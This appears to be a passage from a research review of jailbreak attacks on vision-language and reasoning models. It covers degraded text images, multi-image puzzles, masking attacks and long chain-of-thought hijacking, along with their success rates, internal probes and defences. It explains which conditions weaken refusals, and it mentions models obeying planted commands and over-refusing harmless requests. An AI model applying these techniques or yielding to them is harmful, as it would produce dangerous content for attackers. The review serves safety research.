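Song and colleagues took 770 harmful requests from three benchmarks, put each into a role-play scenario, and turned the result into images at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI). The text prompt only asked the model to answer the question in the picture. In a separate run, they had the model transcribe each image and counted the share of words it got right. Three language models judged the responses, and a person settled the 4.1% of cases where they disagreed. (The judges also counted a response as harmful if it merely agreed to help, so some successes may contain little useful detail.)

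The researchers tested ten models from 2025. The table gives the results for three of them, in percent.

| Input | Claude Sonnet 4.5: words read | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack success | GPT-4.1: words read | GPT-4.1: attack success | Qwen3-VL-235B: words read | Qwen3-VL-235B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | – | 0.0 | – | 12.7 | – | 31.4 |
| 15 DPI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
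| 30 DPI | 44.2 | 0.3 | 64.4 | 31.8 | 47.3 | 35.2 |
| 45 DPI | 87.3 | 30.1 | 75.7 | 31.7 | 87.6 | 67.4 |
| 60 DPI | 89.2 | 42.9 | 82.1 | 32.5 | 92.6 | 66.0 |
| 90 DPI | 92.4 | 36.1 | 88.9 | 12.7 | 94.5 | 66.9 |
| 120 DPI | 98.1 | 11.4 | 93.4 | 12.1 | 96.7 | 50.9 |
| 150 DPI | 99.1 | 0.1 | 98.5 | 4.9 | 98.9 | 37.1 |
| 200 DPI | 99.2 | 0.1 | 98.9 | 2.3 | 99.1 | 35.5 |
| 300 DPI | 99.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 2.1 | 99.2 | 35.1 |

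(Song and colleagues' summary pairs Qwen's peak success rate with a word accuracy of 94.5%, but that accuracy belongs to 90 DPI.)

Plotted against resolution, the success rate forms an inverted U with three ranges:

- **Illegible:** at 15 DPI the models can read almost nothing, so they don't know what the request is and the attack fails. Very low resolution also defeated the diagrams that Luo and colleagues tested.
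- **Legible but degraded:** from about 45 to 120 DPI the models read most of the words, and the success rate reaches its peak.
- **Clear:** from about 150 DPI the models read nearly every word, and the success rate falls again.

The boundaries vary between models. Song and colleagues classify text at 30 DPI as illegible, but GPT-4.1 read 64% of the words at that resolution, and the attack's success rate was already close to its peak.

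The clear images are a better baseline than typed text because they differ from the degraded ones only in resolution. Using them as the baseline raises the measured effect on GPT-4.1 from 20 points to 30. On other models, the rate fell only slightly at high resolution. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from a peak of 57.5% to 48.1% at 300 DPI, and for the open model Intern-S1, it stayed at 90% or more from 60 DPI upwards.

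### Effort or missing words

At the peak, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still misread about one word in nine and GPT-4.1 nearly one in five. If those include the words that reveal the harm, the failure is data-limited, and the blur is a form of concealment. The Claude results fit this explanation well, since the attack stopped working at about the point when Claude stopped misreading words. The transcription scores may also overstate how much the models can see. PaddleOCR, a conventional text reader, got only 66% of the words right in the degraded images, so the models may have guessed some words from context.

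Missing words can't explain everything, though. Qwen3-VL-32B read 99.4% of the words at 200 DPI and 99.7% at 300 DPI, but the success rate fell from 62.7% to 46.4%. That gap is more than six standard errors, and so few extra misread words probably didn't produce it. The cause could be the extra effort of reading or the unusual look of the text.

A simple way to test for missing words would be to type out the model's own faulty transcript and send that as the request. The same words would be wrong, but the model would have nothing to decipher. If the success rate stayed high, the effort of deciphering the text couldn't be the reason.

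Legibility can also confound experiments on other factors. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues found that in two of their tests, adding pictures had also changed how visible the request was. When they kept its visibility fixed, the number of picture regions had no detectable effect.

Song and colleagues also tried the requests without the role-play scenario, which is close to the missing test of a request in plain view. When the images were degraded, the success rate rose from 3.1% to 11.7% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 3.5% to 9.2% on Doubao Seed 1.6, a ByteDance model. Both increases are too large to be chance, so degraded text seems to weaken refusal of undisguised requests. But about nine in ten of the requests with degraded images still failed, and most of the 67% peak on Qwen depended on the role-play.

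### Small text that didn't help the attack

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found no comparable peak. It tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 adversarial prompts shown as images in twelve font sizes. Song and colleagues' 9-point text is 7.5 pixels at 60 DPI and about 19 pixels at 150 DPI (points × DPI / 72), so the text sizes in the two experiments overlap.

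| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Smaller text (%) | Larger text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 42.9 (7.5 pixels) | 0.1 (19 pixels) |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 10.5 (8 pixels) | 17.8 (18 pixels) |

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, the attack success rate on Claude rose to 21.6% at a font size of 10 pixels, then stayed between 16% and 19% at larger sizes. Moderate blur lowered Claude's rate from 18.0% to 14.9%, and heavy blur lowered it to 0.7%. On Qwen3-VL-4B, heavy blur lowered the rate from 43.4% to 25.2%. The researchers didn't measure reading accuracy, so heavy blur may have made the text illegible. The font-size results are harder to dismiss, because the sizes ranged from nearly illegible to clear and should have included any peak in the success rate.

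The prompts may explain the difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues used established jailbreaks. Almost a quarter of these rely on strings of characters found by automated search, which may stop working if the model misreads them. Even so, hard-to-read text evidently doesn't weaken refusal for every kind of prompt.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, studied a related failure, in which a model obeys a command planted in a document. In Qwen3-VL-8B, raising the page resolution or enlarging the font increased obedience to one type of planted command by more than 25 points. If the effort of reading weakened a model's checks in general, obedience should have fallen as the text became easier to read. Planted commands aren't harmful requests, but in both cases the model has to notice that it shouldn't comply.

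### Padding the images

Clear images take up about eight times as many tokens as degraded ones, so the model does more computation on them. To test whether this extra computation makes the model safer, Song and colleagues padded the degraded images to the same number of tokens as the clear ones.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-235B (%) | Doubao Seed 1.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded image | 67.4 | 47.1 |
| Degraded image with padding | 69.4 | 42.1 |
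| Clear image | 35.1 | 4.7 |

Padding barely changed the success rate, so the total number of tokens doesn't explain why clear images are safer. This result also counts against the simplest softmax argument, because roughly eight times as many image tokens didn't clearly weaken refusal. But padding adds tokens only around the words, which still cover far fewer tokens than in a clear image. Enlarging the blurred text instead would test whether that matters.

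### When harm becomes detectable inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of an input from a model's internal activations. Song and colleagues trained one probe per layer to tell harmful from harmless text, using 120 typed examples of each, and then applied the probes to images. The probes detected harm in the early layers when the images were clear, but only in deeper layers when the images were degraded. Song and colleagues infer that deciphering the text occupies the early layers, so harm becomes detectable too late to trigger a refusal.

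Slow reading alone should cause a delay. If the letters take longer to make out, everything about the text should emerge later, including harmless facts such as whether it concerns sport. A second set of probes, trained on a harmless topic, would show whether harm is delayed more than other content. The delay matters only if the model decides early whether to refuse. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that safety verdicts in Qwen2.5-VL form well past the middle layers, which would leave time for a late signal of harm to affect them.

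Models may take more layers to process an image than text, even when the image is easy to read. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that image activations resembled text activations only in later layers, and that copying the later image activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on visual tasks by 4.6 points on average. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) suggests otherwise, at least for Qwen2-VL, where replacing the image activations in the final layers with early ones barely changed the output.

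Probes can also learn to detect wording rather than harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained similar probes on typed requests and got over 98% accuracy on new examples from the same datasets, but the probes recognised at most 44% of harmful requests from other datasets. They had mostly learned typical phrasing and trigger words, which blur might easily obscure in the early layers. In Song and colleagues' favour, their probes did work on clear images, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal directions learned from text carry over to images.

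### A map that can't rule out unfamiliar input

Degraded text may also be unlike the examples in safety training. Song and colleagues reject this explanation based on a t-SNE map of activations in Qwen3-VL-32B, which they made with the method Luo and colleagues used for StructBreak. Activations for illegible images formed separate clusters, but those for degraded images were mixed with those for clear ones. Song and colleagues conclude that the model treats degraded images as ordinary input.

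Such a map is very weak evidence, because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proved that strongly and very weakly clustered data can produce identical maps, and that a map can hide how extreme an outlier is. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes cases where t-SNE puts all the points of a high-dimensional dataset in almost the same place. Two sets of activations can therefore overlap on the map and still differ in the model, perhaps along the few directions that matter for refusal. The hypothesis also doesn't predict any particular map. Luo and colleagues took the opposite pattern, a separate cluster, as a sign of overload too.

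Unusual-looking text can change a model's behaviour even when the model reads it well. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless questions in several fonts and found that a handwriting font lowered accuracy the most. Yet the two models whose reading they checked got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words in that font wrong. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the font being rare in training data.

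### Transcribe, judge, then respond

If reading and safety checking compete for the same resources, doing them one after the other should help. Song and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to transcribe the text in the image, judge whether the transcript is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate fell from about 67% to 4%.

The prompt caused no false refusals on 300 harmless document-reading tasks in any of the three models tested, and their answers became more accurate. It also roughly doubled the length of the output. But the tasks were an easy test, because Song and colleagues had screened out sensitive content. Extra caution usually causes false refusals on harmless requests that look risky. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that the open model LLaVA-CoT refused 31% of such requests before one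 form of safety training and 72% after it.

The fall to 4% fits the distraction hypothesis, because the model finishes deciphering the text before it has to judge it. But a simpler explanation is that the transcript turns the request into ordinary text, which safety training covers best, and that the new prompt includes an instruction to check safety, which the original prompt lacked. The same doubt applied to the GPT-5 filter in the number-chain experiments.

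Song and colleagues' results suggest that requiring a safety check caused much of the drop in the attack's success rate. Typed text needs no deciphering, yet the attack succeeded on 31.4% of typed requests on the same model. Removing the effort of reading should therefore lower the rate from 67% to about 31%, and something else must account for the remaining 27 points of the drop. A demand for caution can change behaviour without changing the workload. When Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models not to answer if they were uncertain, the models declined harmless questions about images that they had previously answered.

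An instruction alone may not be enough when the request is in an image. Yousaf and colleagues told LLaVA-CoT that the input was harmful and that it should refuse. This lowered the attack success rate from 55.6% to 0% for typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for images of text. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model's multimodal reasoning mode was off for the typed requests. Still, transcription probably contributes something beyond the instruction.

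That contribution needn't come from freeing up capacity. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) gave models mathematics problems either as typed text or as clear images of the same text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 50.9% of the problems when they were typed, 39.9% when they were images, and 52.9% when it worked from its own transcript of the images. The text was easy to read, so the gain probably came from having the problem in typed form. Refusal may work similarly. Li and colleagues paired a neutral question with either a harmful photograph or an image of harmful text, and all ten of their models refused more often when the image contained text. If refusal depends on recognising words, blur could weaken it and a transcript could restore it.

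Two earlier defences used transcription for this reason, without relying on the idea of overload. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) has the model check its own answer and, if the answer is unsafe, replaces the image with a text description and asks again. *DefenSee* (2025) also converts images to text, on the grounds that safety controls are more reliable for text.

The three-step prompt also makes the model write more before it answers. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters on typed school mathematics problems, but only 32 when the same problems were in images. A prompt that restores the missing reasoning might improve safety at any resolution. The role-play scenario also calls for a compliant opening, which the three-step prompt replaces with a transcript and a verdict.

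The plainer explanation also helps make sense of the weaker result Luo and colleagues got when they asked models to summarise the request first. A summary may preserve a disguise, while a transcript removes almost all blur.

### The missing controls

Song and colleagues compared only the original prompt and the full three-step prompt. Testing two intermediate prompts would help separate the effects of the steps. One would ask for a transcript and then an answer, with no mention of safety. The other would ask for a safety judgement without a transcript. If the second worked nearly as well as the full prompt, asking for a safety judgement would explain most of the improvement.

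Transcription does not always help by itself. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, transcribing first and solving the problem in a second pass raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 42.5% to 87.9%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.5% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed planted commands far more often in its own transcripts than in the page images, so a transcript without a check can also make a model more likely to obey such commands.

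Even a clear benefit from transcription alone would not show whether effort or illegibility weakens the safety check, because a transcript reduces both. An experiment could separate them by keeping the harmful request in plain typed words and putting harmless instructions about the answer's format in an image, with one clear version and one degraded version. The model would have to decipher the image before answering, but the request would be equally legible in both versions. The distraction hypothesis predicts more harmful answers with the degraded image. If Song and colleagues' results depend on the legibility of the request, both versions should produce harmful answers at the same rate.

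## Puzzles across several images, and whether stronger models fail more

In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues tested harmful requests that a model has to infer from several images, rather than requests made hard to read by dense diagrams or blurred text. Their benchmark, MIR-SafetyBench, from January 2026, has 2,676 items, each with a text prompt and two to four images. The harm emerges only when the model works out how the images relate. Most of the 19 models gave harmful answers to more than half of the items, and models with better reasoning often had higher attack success rates. The researchers suggest that a model may put so much capacity into solving the puzzle that it neglects safety.

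### A puzzle that contains the request

The benchmark uses nine relations between images, grouped into temporal, spatial, semantic and logical. In one of the temporal relations, the images show the beginning and end of a process, and the model has to describe what happened in between. A harmless example would be a bowl of batter and a finished cake.

In MIR-SafetyBench, a model has to solve the puzzle to find out what the request is. The number chain was an auxiliary task, unrelated to the harmful request, so a model could in principle recognise the harm without following the chain. If the MIR-SafetyBench puzzle is too hard, the attack fails because the model can't work out the request. Short of that, a harder puzzle both adds work and hides the harm better, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of distraction. *MIDAS*, another multi-image method, also mixes the two effects, because it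 splits the harmful meaning across several images and relies on the model to reassemble it.

To build the benchmark, Chen, Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rewrite each of 600 harmful questions to fit a relation. They tried each rewritten item on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and revised it for up to five rounds, until Qwen gave a harmful answer and the item passed three other checks. The benchmark therefore consists largely of items that had already worked on that model. The classifier that helped select the items also scored all 19 models, so if it tends to mislabel some kind of harmless answer as harmful, the error could inflate the results twice, during selection and again during scoring.

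### One image or several

To test whether the multi-image puzzles cause the failures, Chen, Lu and colleagues took 546 of the harmful questions and gave five models two versions of each. One version put the harmful intent in a single image, and the other was a puzzle from the benchmark.

| Model | Single image (%) | Several images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 65.2 | 45.8 |
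| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.6 | 81.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6 | 59.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 26.7 | 57.9 | 31.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.5 | 25.2 |

These gaps are large, and the underlying questions were the same. But the puzzles were those kept after the search against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the single-image versions followed an older benchmark's method and apparently weren't selected through a similar search. Some of GPT-4o's 46-point gap must come from this selection, but the comparison can't show how much.

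LLaVA can't take several images, so the researchers joined them side by side into one picture. The attack's success rate still more than doubled. This suggests that the attack works because the request is indirect, whether or not the images arrive separately. As with the number chain, nobody tested a harmless puzzle alongside a plainly worded request.

### Does reasoning strength raise the risk?

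Across the benchmark, the attack success rate ranged from 87.6% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 15.3% for GPT-5.1. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite three patterns to support their claim. The two older models built for single images had lower rates (46.5% and 60.9%) than the other open models. Larger models sometimes had higher rates than smaller ones in the same family. Two reasoning models also had higher rates than their non-reasoning counterparts, with Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking at 78.2% against 74.7% for the Instruct version, and Skywork-R1V3-38B at 85.3% against 81.4% for InternVL3-38B.

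Those last two gaps would be about three and four standard errors if the items were independent, but each harmful question appears in about five items on average, so the true figures are smaller. The rate is only weakly related to model size. In the InternVL3 family, it was 77.8% for the 8B model, 81.4% for the 38B and 74.3% for the 78B.

The pattern reverses among the strongest models. The rate was 64.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.2% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Chen, Lu and colleagues accept that this limits their claim, and propose that stronger reasoning raises the risk only for models that can barely solve the puzzles, while the puzzles are easy enough for frontier models that they stay safe.

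This explanation could be right, and it resembles the one Luo and colleagues gave for their smaller models' resistance to diagrams. It needs the same check, a separate measure of how well each model understands the task. Without that measure, the explanation can fit a low rate in a weak model, a high rate in a middling model and a low rate in a strong model. OpenAI and Google may also have done more safety training than the makers of the open models, and a comparison across companies can't rule that out.

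The differences between relations also do little to show whether distraction causes the failures. Chen, Lu and colleagues say that the risk rises with a puzzle's cognitive demand, citing the often high success rates of logical relations such as decomposition. But analogy, another of their logical relations, had the lowest success rate of all nine relations on GPT-5.1 and all three Gemini models, though it had the highest on GLM. Decomposition also breaks a harmful aim into innocent-looking questions, so concealment could explain its high rates.

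### Safe answers that weren't refusals

A simpler reason for stronger models to have higher rates is that they understand more of the puzzles:

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{answers harmfully} \mid \text{understands})$$

Suppose a weak model understands 60% of the puzzles and a strong one 95%, and each gives harmful answers to 80% of those it understands. Their attack success rates will be 48% and 76%, although the strong model is no worse at refusing.

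Chen, Lu and colleagues collected evidence on this by having DeepSeek-R1 sort the safe responses into explained refusals, bare refusals, misunderstandings and evasions (harmless but unhelpful answers from a model that seems to have understood). The table shows their figures converted to shares of all responses, with the two kinds of refusal combined.

| Model | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Misunderstood (%) | Evaded (%) |
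|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5 | 2.1 | 24.9 | 26.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 74.7 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 78.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 18.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 85.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 45.4 | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 76.2 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 hardly ever refused. It looks safer than the other open models mostly because it misunderstood a quarter of the puzzles and evaded another quarter.

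Differences in understanding also explain most of the gap between the two Kimi models. The Thinking version's rate of harmful answers was 3.5 percentage points higher, and its rate of misunderstanding was 3.2 points lower. Among the items each model understood, the success rates were 79.0% and 80.0%. For InternVL3 and Skywork, counting only the understood items reduces the gap from 3.9 points to 2.7, so understanding explains only part of it.

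None of these four models refused more than 2.3% of the items, so extra reasoning had very few refusals to disrupt. The low rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, by contrast, come mainly from refusals. The distinction between misunderstanding and evasion is uncertain, because DeepSeek-R1 had to infer what a model had understood from what it wrote.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also examined harmful answers by hand and found two main types of failure. In the more common type, the model seemed to put solving the puzzle ahead of safety. In the other, the answer included safety warnings but still gave the harmful procedure. The distraction hypothesis can't easily explain the second type, because a model that writes a warning has detected the harm. The researchers don't report how many answers were of each type.

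### Concentrated attention in harmful answers

Chen, Lu and colleagues' most direct evidence for overload is a difference between harmful and safe answers in attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread. They examined the open models Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MiniCPM-o 2.6, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. For each token of an answer, they computed the entropy of its attention to the tokens before it. They divided each answer into segments, averaged the entropy separately for harmful and safe answers, and subtracted one average from the other in every layer.

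With several images, harmful answers had lower attention entropy, meaning that attention was more concentrated. In the two ordinary models, the difference appeared in many layers and throughout the answer. In the two reasoning models, it appeared mainly in the early segments, which roughly correspond to the reasoning before the final answer. With a single image, the researchers found no clear pattern.

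The contrast between one image and several is interesting, but the "safe" and harmful answers differed in more than safety. Chen, Lu and colleagues left out answers shorter than 1,000 characters, which would remove most refusals. These models rarely refused, so the "safe" group must consist largely of evasions and misunderstandings. The comparison is therefore mostly between specific harmful instructions and vaguer text. A specific answer may well need more concentrated attention even when the subject is harmless. Harmless puzzles with specific and vague answers would have been a useful control.

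Answer length could also contribute to the difference in entropy in the ordinary models. The entropy measure isn't normalised, so its maximum rises with the number of tokens a model can attend to. With several images, where safe answers had higher entropy, they were also clearly longer. They averaged 811 tokens against 639 for harmful answers in Qwen, and 478 against 438 in MiniCPM. With a single image, Qwen's averages were nearly equal and MiniCPM's harmful answers were longer. The effect of length is probably small, because the images and prompt also contribute many tokens. Length also can't explain the result for GLM, whose safe and harmful answers were almost the same length.

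Chen, Lu and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Entropy also can't distinguish attention to the puzzle from attention to the harmful content. One improvement would be to sample several answers to the same item and compare the harmful ones with the safe ones, which would control for differences between items.

### Base models and their reasoning versions

A fairer way to study reasoning strength is to compare a model with a version of itself given extra training in reasoning. Sima, Cong and colleagues (2025) did this in *VisCRA* for three open base models, using two existing sets of harmful requests with images, HADES and MM-SafetyBench. They also tested their own attack, VisCRA, which hides part of the picture and has the model work out what is missing before responding to the request.

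| Model | HADES (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | HADES with VisCRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.3 | 49.7 | 79.7 |
| MM-EUREKA-Qwen (reasoning) | 32.2 | 50.9 | 79.3 |
| R1-Onevision (reasoning) | 65.1 | 75.9 | 83.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | 26.3 | 33.5 | 61.2 |
| MM-EUREKA-InternVL (reasoning) | 34.6 | 44.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 3.2 | 22.1 | 69.5 |
| LLaVA-CoT (reasoning) | 25.3 | 63.4 | 79.9 |

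Sima and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between visual reasoning and safety. The increases for R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT are large, but MM-EUREKA-Qwen, which comes from the same base model as R1-Onevision, had almost the same rates as that base model. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to weaken its refusals, and the training method or data may matter more than the reasoning. Fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions that contain no refusals could weaken safety training regardless of the skill being taught.

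Lost safety training can't be the full explanation. When Sima and colleagues prompted the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL to reason step by step about the image, its rate on HADES rose from 30% to 62%, close to R1-Onevision's. The prompt didn't change the model's weights, but it made the model begin with a harmless description and write a longer answer. The same prompt raised Llama's rate only from 3% to 11%.

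They also noticed that if such a prompt led the model to describe a harmful picture in too much detail early on, the model often refused. This is hard to explain by a simple limit on capacity, since a long description takes more work than a short one. It fits better with the idea, raised by the blurred-text experiments, that refusal depends on the harm appearing in words.

Sima and colleagues designed VisCRA to avoid these early descriptions by hiding the most revealing part of the picture. To test whether the choice of region mattered, they repeated the attack with the same instructions but hid a random region instead. The table averages results from two of the five HADES topics.

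| Model | Original HADES (%) | Random region hidden (%) | Revealing region hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 19.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| MM-EUREKA-Qwen | 13.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 32.0 | 49.5 |

In both masked versions, the model had to infer what the mask hid and then respond, so the workload was about the same. Yet hiding the revealing region added another 16 to 19 points. That increase looks like an effect of concealment, although Sima and colleagues add that a random mask can also make the model's reasoning incoherent. The cause of the initial rise of 28 to 32 points is less clear. It could be the extra work, a compliant opening, or random masks that happened to cover something revealing.

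OpenAI's o4-mini, among the strongest visual reasoners in the experiment, had by far the lowest attack success rates. VisCRA raised its rate on HADES from 0.4% to 11.7%, and GPT-4o's from 9.6% to 56.6%. As with GPT-5.1, a model that reasons well can evidently also refuse firmly.

If reasoning and refusal share a limited capacity, a jailbreak should also make a model worse at reasoning. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) has some evidence of this. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, jailbreaks reduced performance more on benchmarks that needed more reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in each. The correlation was weaker in Sonnet 4 and largely absent in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the five models. The paper suggests competition for capacity as one possible mechanism but doesn't test it. A correlation of 0.90 with the reported p-value of 0.04 implies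 only five benchmarks. Small errors would also do more damage in a longer chain of reasoning, even if reasoning and refusal didn't compete for capacity.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) suggests otherwise. It reports that steering only the early steps of a model's reasoning mitigates attacks while preserving reasoning ability. If a small early correction is enough, the model probably had the capacity to reason and resist attacks at the same time.

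### Models released in late 2026

The newest models that Chen, Lu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1, date from November 2025. Developers have since published safety results for several newer models, but none of the tests described below includes an auxiliary visual task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests using a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, attackers that adapt over several turns, and disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra was more robust than earlier models to both kinds of jailbreak, and generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the image requests. The fixed prompts somewhat favor Astra because attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier models. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%.

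Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations, and that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Researchers who test a model without those instructions may therefore overstate the risk to the website's users. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, summarises the safety of answers to images in a single automated score, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of attack.

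Independent testing has been broader but covers older models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) combined ordinary safety benchmarks with established jailbreaks, for both text and images. Under the text jailbreaks, it reports worst-case safety scores of 82% for GPT-5.2, 12% for Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast, so models of the same generation can differ widely.

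No one seems to have published results for the number chain, or for any other auxiliary visual task, on GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as better at vision than its predecessor. These models' resistance to other jailbreaks is a poor guide to how they would handle the number chain. On o4-mini, VisCRA succeeded only about 11% of the time, but the full number-chain method, which also disguised the request, succeeded 88.6% of the time.

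## Long reasoning before the harmful request

Several of the models in the puzzle experiments are reasoning models, which write out their working (a chain of thought) before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) had such models work through a long harmless puzzle before responding to a harmful request. The experiments use only text, but they go further than most of the image studies by intervening inside a model as well as measuring its attention.

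Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. They compared it with Mousetrap, H-CoT and AutoRAN, three earlier jailbreaks for reasoning models.

| Model | Mousetrap (%) | H-CoT (%) | AutoRAN (%) | Long puzzle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 60 | 69 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 65 | 47 | 94 |
| Grok 3 mini | 60 | 66 | 61 | 100 |
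| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 11 | 5 | 94 |

The new attack was clearly the strongest, but the comparison can't show that long reasoning made it so, because it includes no version with a short puzzle or without a puzzle. Zhao and colleagues also refined their inputs according to how the target model responded, so the reported success rates aren't for a single attempt. The full example they publish disguises the request as well as adding a puzzle.

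A pilot experiment varied the length of the reasoning on s1-32B, an open reasoning model. The attack success rate was 27% when the researchers cut the reasoning down to a placeholder, 51% at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The experiment included no puzzle, so the model was presumably reasoning about the harmful request itself, and distraction by other work is unlikely to explain the increase. Longer reasoning may have given the model more room to plan its answer.

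Zhao and colleagues also tried the puzzle attack on GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The success rate was 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With only 50 requests, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Refusal dilution

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. They propose that harmful words in the context strengthen a model's refusal signal and harmless words weaken it. When harmless reasoning fills nearly all of the context, the signal becomes too weak to cause a refusal. A 50-token request makes up 5% of a 1,000-token context, but only about 0.1% of a 47,000-token one.

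In its simplest form, the idea is a weighted average. Let $a$ be the share of attention on the harmful words, $r_h$ the contribution of those words to the refusal signal, and $r_o$ the contribution of everything else:

$$R = a\,r_h + (1-a)\,r_o$$

Suppose $r_h$ is 1 and $r_o$ is −0.2. If the harmful words get 25% of the attention, $R$ is 0.10, and if they get 10%, it is −0.08. A model that refused whenever $R$ was above zero would refuse at 25% and answer at 10%, even though the request is the same.

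Dilution depends on the amount of other content, not its difficulty. Copying out 10,000 tokens of digits should weaken the signal about as much as 10,000 tokens of difficult logic. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare easy and hard reasoning of the same length, so their results don't distinguish dilution from a limit on how much work a model can do at once.

### The refusal signal after a long puzzle

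Most of the internal tests used Qwen3-14B, an open text model. Zhao and colleagues found its refusal direction and confirmed that it strongly influences refusal. Removing the direction from the model's activations raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it during harmless instructions reduced the share that the model answered from 94% to 1%.

They then measured the refusal signal at the last token of an input:

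$$R = h_{\text{last}} \cdot v_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at that token and $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. To vary the length of the reasoning, they had the model reason about a puzzle for 47,000 tokens, then cut text from the middle to make five shorter versions, down to 1,000 tokens. All the versions had the same ending, which is a good control because the activation at the last token depends heavily on the words just before it.

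The refusal signal in the later layers fell as the reasoning got longer, both for plain harmful requests and for those inside a well-known jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues plot the fall layer by layer but don't give a single figure for it. They found a weaker version of the same trend in gpt-oss-20b between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

The main problem is where the refusal signal was measured. Each version stops at the end of the puzzle reasoning and leaves out the model's later reasoning about the request. A model that has just finished a puzzle may well have a weak refusal signal that could recover once the model turns to the request. Measuring at the first token of the answer would be more informative.

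Zhao and colleagues also plotted the signal for harmless instructions at all six lengths, but they don't give a number for the gap between harmful and harmless instructions. The gap matters because if the signal fell equally for both, the model could still tell them apart as well as before.

The refusal direction may not capture the whole decision either. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to reverse refusals in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by changing its activations. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the model's written reasoning fixed, 70% when they removed the reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the altered activations. The written reasoning evidently helped sustain the refusals. This suggests another possible explanation for the puzzle attack: reasoning about a puzzle, however long, contains no thoughts about harm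 and so doesn't support a refusal.

### The share of attention on harmful words

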